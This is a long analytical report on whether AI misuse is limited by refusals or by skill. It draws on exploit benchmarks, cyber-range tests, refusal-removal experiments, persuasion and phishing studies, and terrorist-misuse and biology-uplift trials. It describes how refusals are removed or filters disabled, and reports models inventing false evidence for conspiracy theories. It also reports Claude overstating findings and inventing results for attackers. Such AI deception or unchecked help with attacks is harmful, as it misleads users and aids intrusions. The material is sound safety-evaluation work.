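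The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither these methods nor further sampling raised the score by more than 4 percentage points. To estimate the effect of many more tries, they fitted the curve

chance of success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in a single try and α allows for tries that fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, all tries are independent. If α were 0.5, a hundred tries would be worth only ten independent ones. From their fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could afford that many while searching published code for flaws on a private machine, but on a live system hundreds of failed attempts would risk discovery.

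In biology, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b at first refused every question in an open-ended set about biological threats and scored zero, but after the two kinds of training it scored above the researchers' approximate expert baseline of 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. The trained model still fell short of experts at the harder task of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Answering the threat questions was therefore largely willingness-bound for this model, while finding errors in laboratory procedures and solving the security exercises remained capability-bound.

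OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological skill by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. To test whether this had worked, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had the same reduction in biology training data. After they removed refusals from both models, the two scored about equally on biology tests, so the filtering seems to have had little effect on those scores.

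Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Three outside parties reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The conclusion still depends on how well the researchers trained the model. They acknowledge that their training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software and that the model had only simple tools. Other researchers have got better results by dividing an attack among several agents.

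The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it seems, because it shows only that one open-weight model was no better at these tests than a closed model available at the time. Both models are now old. Wallace and colleagues warn that small advances in open-weight models could eventually add up to a dangerous level, even if no single release adds much. Developers therefore need to judge the absolute level of risk as well as the increase over existing models.

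### Unlocking an ability and teaching one

Removing refusals unlocks an ability the model already has, which raises w in the formula. Training the model in a skill can give it an ability it lacked, which raises c. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can undo a model's safety training or train it to perform better at harmful tasks.

The formula splits the gain into a part due to extra attempts and a part due to a change in success per attempt. The table below shows the results, in percentage points, for the experiments with enough data. The last two rows are approximate because their scores allow partial credit.

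| Experiment | Result before → after | Extra attempts | Change per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, long programs | 22 → 90 | +60 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, short programs | 94 → 89 | +5 | −9 |
| Small Qwen2.5 models, refusal edit | 46 → 50 | +3 | +1 |
| Small Qwen2.5 models, security training | 46 → 87 | +9 | +32 |

Unlocking accounts for most of the gain in the first row and less than a quarter in the last. For gpt-oss-120b on the security exercises, extra attempts contributed nothing, so any improvement had to come from better attempts.

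Success per attempt can change without the model having learned anything. The 9-point rise in the first row probably reflects the small number of attempts before removal, since the edit contained no examples for the model to learn from. The 32-point rise in the last row could come from new skill or from a better match with the scoring. Testing the trained model on a different kind of task, where answers either work or fail when run, would help distinguish these two explanations.

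Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on harmless conversations, many of which contained refusals of harmful requests. Its compliance with dangerous security requests still rose from 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, while its accuracy hardly changed. The model learned nothing about attacks from these conversations, so it already knew whatever it could then tell an attacker. The result also means that someone who adapts a model for an innocent purpose may weaken its refusals by accident.

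Training on correct solutions can both unlock an ability the model already has and teach it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a model's deliberately hidden coding skill with a single correct example, which is too little to have taught the skill from nothing. A gain that appears after a few examples and extends to other kinds of task therefore suggests that the model already had the ability, while slow improvement over hundreds of examples, limited to similar tasks, looks more like teaching. These are tendencies, and unlocking a narrowly hidden ability can also require examples of exactly the right kind.

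Removing a model's refusals also costs far less than training it in attack skills. Carleo and colleagues removed refusals with rented computing power and then ran the edited models on an ordinary laptop. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of more than a million dollars for training in attack skills, and gained almost nothing in computer security. An attacker with a capability-bound task may do better to wait for a more capable model than to train the current one.

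However, the training has to be done only once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect that only well-resourced attackers will be able to modify the largest open-weight models, because of the computing power and expertise required. They also point out that anyone who has made a harmful version can share it. If a well-funded group taught a model to write exploits and published the weights, other attackers could download a model both able and willing to write them, though they would still need the hardware to run it.

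## Exploit development and penetration testing by AI agents

Removing a 2024 language model's refusals would hardly have made it better at breaking into computers, because it failed at most of the break-ins it attempted. In December 2026, the UK government's AI testers announced that two newer models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed. Lack of skill was the main obstacle to such an attack for older models, while safeguards matter much more for the newest ones. The size of this change depends on which part of an attack a test measures.

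### From a flaw to an intrusion

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually has an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, but a crash alone is of little use to most attackers. Exploiting the flaw means using that misbehaviour to make the program carry out the attacker's instructions.

An intrusion usually takes more than a working exploit. The attacker has to work out which machines are vulnerable, get into one of them, use it to reach others, and get past any defenses on the way to the data or account they want. An AI agent may therefore perform very differently on a test of exploit writing than on a test of whole intrusions.

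### Older models rarely refused and usually failed

Yang and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems. On average, only 26 per cent of the models' exploits had the intended effect. The models refused in only 6 of 648 runs, so counting refusals as failures would have lowered this average by at most about 1 percentage point.

Most of the failed exploits contained ordinary mistakes. Nearly half left out information that the attack needed, and in about a third the model had changed correct characters that looked like errors. The models still did better than a simple search of a public exploit collection, which produced a working attack 6 per cent of the time.

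Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o carry out whole attacks in a fixed sequence of steps, three times on each system. It succeeded in about 11 of the 36 runs. It succeeded in 18 when the researchers gave it the experts' list of possible weaknesses, in 19 when they removed the weaknesses that did not apply to the system, and in 24 when they also told it which ones to attack first. The model failed in the other 12 runs even with this help, so it was weak at writing exploits as well as at finding and choosing weaknesses.

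One of the 12 systems contained an essential flaw that was missing from all public records. None of the nine models found it.

### ExploitGym

In May 2026, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) tested exploit writing on a much larger scale. It used 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the component that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. An agent received the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours and one attempt to make the program run unauthorised code and retrieve a hidden flag. A second AI agent read the record of each success to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

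The main test was meant to measure skill. The researchers used approved-access programmes, through which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their filters for security research, but the models kept their trained refusals. The researchers also turned off the defenses that normally protect such software.

| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw | Exploits of any flaw | Intended flaw, standard defenses on |
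|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 11 | 0 |

The second column of results is probably the better guide to misuse, because an attacker rarely cares which flaw lets them in. Agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they had been given and used that instead. In that column, GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview, and each broke into roughly a quarter of the targets.

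Those two models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and Anthropic helped run its tests. Two AI judges checked GPT-5.5's exploits, but only one checked Mythos Preview's. When that one judge was compared with human experts, it made 2 mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

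Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit. Across all their runs, including some longer ones, the models solved 239 of the tasks. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17 per cent of the whole benchmark but 66 per cent of the tasks known to be solvable. Its true success rate on exploitable flaws lies between those figures, so it might succeed on most of them.

### The most that refusals could explain

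GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused 23. We can use these counts to calculate how much refusals could have lowered each model's score.

GPT-5.4 succeeded at 54 of the 862 tasks it did not refuse, or 6.3 per cent. At that rate, the 36 refused tasks would have added about 2 successes. GLM-5.1 succeeded at 4 of the 875 tasks it did not refuse, or 0.5 per cent, so its 23 refused tasks would have added about 0.1 successes.

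These estimates would be too low if the refused tasks were easier than the others. At most, if the models had succeeded at every task they refused, GPT-5.4's total would be 90 (10 per cent of the benchmark) and GLM-5.1's would be 27 (3 per cent). Both models would still fail the great majority of tasks. GPT-5.4 would also still be well behind GPT-5.5, so refusals can't account for the gap between them.

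The limit is less informative for models at the bottom of the table. GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.6 with 27 successes, but it would have to succeed at all 23 of the other tasks after succeeding at only 4 of 875.

The calculation covers only refusals that the researchers recognised and leaves out attempts in which a model deliberately held back. The approved-access programmes apply only to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they could not have lifted any filter on GLM-5.1 or Gemini.

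### GPT-5.5 with its filters on

When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. In 88.2 per cent of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools. In the rest, it made an average of 4.4 requests and got no further than examining the target. The researchers used their ordinary prompts, so they did not test how well the filters would stop someone trying to get round them.

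With the filters off, GPT-5.5 still failed to exploit the intended flaw in 87 per cent of the tasks, so the benchmark as a whole is capability-bound for this model. However, only the filters stopped it on the 120 tasks it could do, and an attacker may need only one working exploit. Removing the model's trained refusals would not have helped an attacker while the filters were blocking every attempt.

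GPT-5.5 used an estimated $34.55 of computing per task, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Including failed attempts, each success cost roughly $260, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. At these costs, a success rate of 13 per cent can be good enough for someone with many flaws to try, though the figures apply only to software without its usual defenses.

### Runs abandoned as "not exploitable"

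Some low scores in ExploitGym come from models that stopped early without explicitly refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this because they had concluded that the flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 succeeded at fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

The other models all spent longer on the average task than on the tasks they solved, as expected if they kept trying when a task was hard. Opus 4.7 did the opposite, averaging 22 minutes on the tasks it solved and 14 minutes across the whole benchmark. Its 7 successes are therefore a poor estimate of what it could do with more persistence. Because it stopped early so often, the researchers also ran it below the maximum reasoning level, which makes its results harder to compare with those of Opus 4.6.

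Some of the abandoned flaws may have been impossible to exploit. Others may have been beyond the model's skill, or the model may have been reluctant to continue and given a technical reason instead. Testers could narrow down the explanation by looking at abandoned tasks that another model solved, where the verdict "not exploitable" must be wrong. They could then tell the model that an exploit exists and see whether it succeeds. In a few runs, agents that reached the same verdict looked for a different flaw and used it to break in.

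Wang and colleagues let two models run for six hours, and the extra time helped only the stronger one. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, so its two-hour score understates what it could do for an attacker who let it run longer.

### Standard defenses

Operating systems and browsers have built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Some put data at unpredictable memory locations, and others confine a program so that an attacker who controls it can do less damage. Wang and colleagues switched these protections on and reran the tasks that each model had solved without them.

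With these defenses in place, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models, which had solved 38 tasks between them, solved none. The defenses work whether or not the model is willing to help, so they would still protect a target from someone who had removed every refusal and filter.

The fall probably exaggerates the effect of the defenses. Each model had attempted each task only once, and an agent that succeeded might well have failed on a second attempt under the same conditions. Rerunning the solved tasks without the defenses would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

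The defenses also widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 without them and 15 times as many with them. A test on unprotected software can therefore understate how far a weaker model trails the best one against a normal target. The effect of the defenses also depended on the software. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes against the browser component and GPT-5.5 kept only 3 of 27, but GPT-5.5 kept more of its successes against Linux.

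### Single exploits and longer attacks

Exploiting one known flaw is much easier for current agents than getting through a network. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) tests agents on tasks of increasing difficulty built from real flaws. In 17 tasks, the agent attacks one vulnerable machine. Seven tasks involve several machines, some of which may be secure, and in five more the agent must break into one machine to reach the next. The last three put a vulnerable website behind an up-to-date firewall that blocks suspicious requests. An agent gets five tries at each task.

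The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 17 single-machine tasks and none of the three with a firewall. Several models could exploit one of the flaws on a machine by itself, but none succeeded when they had to pick out the same target from a group of machines.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten newer models. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

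| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chain of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 |

The scores for chains seem to include partial credit, because five all-or-nothing tasks could not produce a score of 0.133. No model finished the hardest chain, which linked three flaws across two networks. The firewall results are unclear. According to the report's text, no model got past a firewall, but in its table Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each have a score of 0.333.

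All ten models failed the hardest chain, but this is weaker evidence of bad planning than it seems. A model that exploits 59 per cent of single flaws would get through a chain of three flaws of average difficulty only about 21 per cent of the time. Adding up the same estimate for all ten models gives fewer than one expected success. The records of the runs are better evidence of bad planning, because they show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but then failed to use what they had learned there, or lost track of the overall goal.

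The software that turns a model into an agent also had a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.267 on the chains with an agent that Liu, Huang and colleagues had designed, but about 0.07 with an existing one. The later study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the existing agent, so the model's lower score of 0.133 does not mean it was less skilled than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Neither study separates refusals from failures in its scores. The 2025 paper lists the models' safety defenses as one possible reason why open-weight models did badly, along with weak skills and trouble keeping track of long tasks. In the 2026 results, Grok-4 solved only 1 of the 17 single-machine tasks, fewer than any other model. Liu, Yu and colleagues do not say which safeguards were active in these tests, so that score could reflect refusals, blocked requests or a lack of skill.

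### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on computer security tasks. The models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

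AISI tests whole intrusions on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on it that month and then built harder ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* gives no details of the safeguards in the April test.

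AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The agent must obtain a credential for an administrator account in the research network, without hints or internet access. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

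AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Mathur describes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. A model with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent could still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs, but the difference between the old and new models is too large to be due to chance.

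The bottleneck clearly changed from capability to willingness between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. The success rate per attempt, c, rose from about 0 to close to 1, so almost every attempt that safeguards stop on an Astra model would otherwise have succeeded. AISI tested the models without safeguards, so its results do not show what share of attempts the real safeguards would stop.

The result also depends on how long the models could work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so under ExploitGym's two-hour limit it would have failed every time and the task would have looked capability-bound.

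A mistake in the setup made the attack easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. Mathur quotes the researchers as calling this "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already partly inside. The mistake was in the simulated network, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, presumably had the same advantage. Other features made the attack easier than a real one would be. No security team watched the network or responded, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

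Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Engadget, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. Better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, according to Help Net Security. AISI plans to fix the setup mistake and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

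## Tasks limited by refusal, by the user's resources, or by neither

Language models could write persuasive messages long before they could break into a company network. Deception is therefore more likely than exploit writing to be limited by refusal, but only where models do refuse. They already comply with some requests, and with others their help isn't enough for the user to carry out the task.

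### Persuasion and deceptive messages

The best evidence of models' persuasive skill comes from harmless topics, where they have little reason to refuse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved opinions another 4.6 points beyond that.

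Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them improved the debaters' results by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied, so a persuader who invents evidence may lose little credibility.

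In the last experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading matters a great deal to a propagandist but hardly at all to a fraudster, who needs to persuade the victim only once. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation about a policy or a real charity, so the experiments measure how well a model argues but not whether it can get a stranger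 to reply, which a fraudster also needs.

Evidence on phishing (deceptive messages meant to make someone reveal a password, open a file or send money) is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, where model-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated the realism of model-written emails at 4.17 on average, while another group gave 3.77 to examples from APWG, an industry body that tracks phishing. Readers were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal or had a more credible sender. These ratings may not reflect how people act when an email arrives in their own inbox.

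### How often models decline to deceive

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion with and without refusals. Each American participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed by further training, and another used the ordinary version.

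Removing the safeguards made little difference because GPT-4o rarely refused even with them in place. Both versions tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 with the modified model and by 11.9 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither a lack of skill nor refusals prevented GPT-4o from carrying out this kind of deception.

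The researchers later tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, and told them they could invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

Only GPT-5.2 usually declined. It refused outright in about 16 per cent of conversations, and in about 63 per cent it argued against the theory instead. The formula S = w × c gives a declined request zero value to the attacker, but here the value was negative, because participants believed the theory less afterwards. If GPT-5.2 without its refusals were as persuasive as the other three models, removing them would shift the average result by 30 to 37 points. The task is probably willingness-bound for GPT-5.2, although a propagandist could use one of the other models.

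A developer can also make a model's attempts less effective. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it tried to promote the theory in 85.2 per cent of conversations, and belief rose by only 4.55 points on average. In the other 14.8 per cent, belief fell by 14.4 points. If e is the average effect when the model did try, then

4.55 ≈ 0.852 × e + 0.148 × (−14.4)

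which gives e ≈ 7.8, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model. Slightly more than half of the total fall therefore came from weaker attempts, and the rest from the model declining. The instruction did not make the model harmless, because it could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively. It also offers no protection against someone who controls the model's instructions and can delete it.

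Two other results suggest that the harm is limited. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point, though outside a study, someone who has been misled may never have that conversation. Participants were also much less willing to post in favour of a theory than to believe it. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, the share who said they would do so publicly rose by 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. A campaign that needs its targets to spread the message would therefore achieve less than the changes in belief suggest.

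### Terrorist misuse below the ceiling of capability

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, reported a pilot test of what models will do for terrorists. It argues that, among the tasks a model is capable of, what matters most is which requests the model fulfils, for whom and on what pretext. It expects every leading model to contain dangerous knowledge eventually, because the ability to reason like a trained chemist includes an understanding of explosives. The organisation thinks it fair to judge developers on their safeguards, because they can test and improve these between releases.

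The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse listed by the organisation. Each request came in three versions with the same technical content, which stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no particular purpose. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those that stated a research purpose. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents.

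The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests, and about a third of all answers gave useful help beyond what an ordinary search would find. So about three-quarters of the answers that weren't full refusals were useful. If that rate also held for the refused requests, removing every refusal would raise the share of useful answers from a third to about three-quarters. The true gain may be smaller, because the models most often refused requests about explosives, which are probably harder to answer correctly. Two models in the pilot whose refusals had already been removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, but these rates measure only willingness and don't show whether the answers were useful.

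Tech Against Terrorism tested the common objection that terrorists could find the same information online. It ran equivalent web searches and graded how much each model's answer added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. This count gives little indication of how often models give such answers, and someone who had one would still have more to do to produce a working weapon. The organisation replies that small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation, but the pilot did not test this because it allowed only one question and one answer.

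The organisation calls its figures lower bounds because it used no follow-up questions or jailbreaks. That is a reasonable description of the figures for willingness, since a persistent user would get more answers. It is less certain for the usefulness figures, because graders can credit an answer that would fail in practice. The organisation also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count alone can't show how many of these plots or attacks would have failed without the AI.

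### Requests that models already accept

Current models refuse some offensive cybersecurity tasks so rarely that an attacker has almost no refusals to remove. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports in its abstract that six of eight leading models never refused to identify vulnerabilities in real systems. The full paper shows that this result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the request.

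The zero-refusal result comes from tasks in which agents examined live websites and wrote a plan for testing their security. The instructions did not allow them to attack the sites. GPT-5.2 refused 13 per cent of these tasks and Nvidia's Nemotron Super refused 4 per cent. In more realistic tests, the researchers added their own vulnerable pages to what looked like the real websites of governments, hospitals, power companies and transport systems, and told the agents to find the flaws. Three models never refused these tests and three others refused at most 5 per cent of them, but GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21 per cent and GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent.

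The models refused much more often when the targets were least realistic. When bare demonstration pages appeared at real web addresses, five of the eight models refused 85 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these tasks and none of the realistic ones. When asked afterwards why they had attempted the realistic tasks, models often cited the authorisation and limits stated in the request. Refusals therefore depended more on the wording and the address than on the danger to a real organisation.

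The demonstration pages also show that different models can be limited by different things on the same 20 tasks. The researchers calculated a score for each model by multiplying its success rate on the pages at a local address by the share of tasks it accepted when the pages had real addresses. Dividing that score by the share accepted gives the expected score if the model refused nothing.

| Model | Refused | Score with refusals | Expected score without refusals |
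|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% |

These tasks are willingness-bound for Claude Opus 4.5 and capability-bound for Nemotron, while Gemini 3.1 Pro already does most of them. Opus 4.5 never refused on the realistic pages, so removing its refusals would add nothing there. The researchers report that skill fell only slightly on those pages, so neither refusal nor lack of skill limited most of the models much. The researchers put flaws in both sets of pages, so a well-maintained website would be harder to attack.

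Whether the models were wrong to comply is debatable. After a first look at the live websites, they identified the sites as real in 44 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but a model has no reliable way to check whether a site's owner has agreed to a test. Of 800 runs on the realistic pages, only 18 ended with a refusal after the agent had recognised that the site was real. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes that agents inspect the target before deciding whether to comply, and always refuse to attack critical services such as hospitals and power grids.

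A model that never refuses can still be limited by its skill. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, but on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. Moonshot published the weights days later. For that attack, people who download the model gain little by removing its refusals and would gain much more by making it better at long tasks.

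For *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) wrote 28 harmful tasks, including bribery, blackmail and phishing. In an ordinary chat, Llama 3.1 refused to advise on any of them. With tools such as simulated email, the 70-billion-parameter version completed 18 of the tasks and refused only 7.

Refusals still limited the agent in this case. It attempted 21 of the 28 tasks and succeeded at 18, or 86 per cent of its attempts. At that rate, it would complete 24 tasks if it never refused. After Lermen and colleagues removed its refusals, it completed 26. The difference between 24 and 26 means little because the task set is small and the agent judged its own success in some tasks. Two years later, the result is mainly useful as a warning to testers that a refusal rate measured in chat can be a poor predictor of how often the same model refuses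 when it has tools.

### When the user can't turn help into results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques.

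Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) who had only the internet. This result can be attributed to the users' own limits only if the models were willing to help. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, but these would still have had their trained refusals. However, the tasks used ordinary laboratory cells and a virus that does not cause disease, so the models had little reason to refuse. Refusals are therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, although someone who asked openly for help with a dangerous virus might be refused much more often.

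The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

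Some of the failures came from the models, which often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Participants were therefore limited by the models' errors, their own inability to catch them, and a lack of practical skill.

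When the work stays on a computer, beginners gain much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

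The lowest plausible gain in that study is about the same as the highest in the laboratory trial. The tasks and participants differed too much for the gap to measure the effect of practical work alone, but it shows how far a written test can overstate what a novice will achieve at the bench. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle in the computer study, since 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so novices missed some of the help available because they did not ask for it or did not trust a correct answer. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer models may make fewer of the errors that beginners miss.

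Skilled attackers are better able to catch a model's mistakes, but checking takes time. In 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* cites the case as evidence that attackers can readily convince an agent that it is doing legitimate security testing. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to verify its claims. Because Claude was already complying, removing more of its refusals would have helped them little, whereas a more accurate model would have saved them much of that checking.

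## Choosing safeguards to fit the bottleneck

Trained refusals and deployment filters lower the attempt rate w. Keeping knowledge out of a model lowers its conditional success c, and that reduction remains after someone removes the refusals. Defenses on the target lower an attack's chance of success whichever model the attacker uses. They add a third factor to the formula:

success against a real target = w × c × t

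Here t is the share of the model's working attacks that still work against a defended target. If w is 0.1, c is 0.9 and t is 0.2, then 1.8 per cent of requests lead to a successful attack. Removing refusals raises that to 18 per cent. If the developer had also reduced c to 0.3, the figure would be only 6 per cent.

| Safeguard | Effect | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Lowers w | The model does the task well | Jailbreaks, or edits to published weights |
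| Deployment filter | Lowers w | The model does the task well and its weights are private | Attacks split into harmless-looking requests |
| Filtered training data | Lowers c | The task needs specialised knowledge | Retraining, or supplying the knowledge in the request |
| Restricted access | Sets w separately for each group of users | Defenders need a skill that attackers could misuse | Stolen or wrongly approved accounts |
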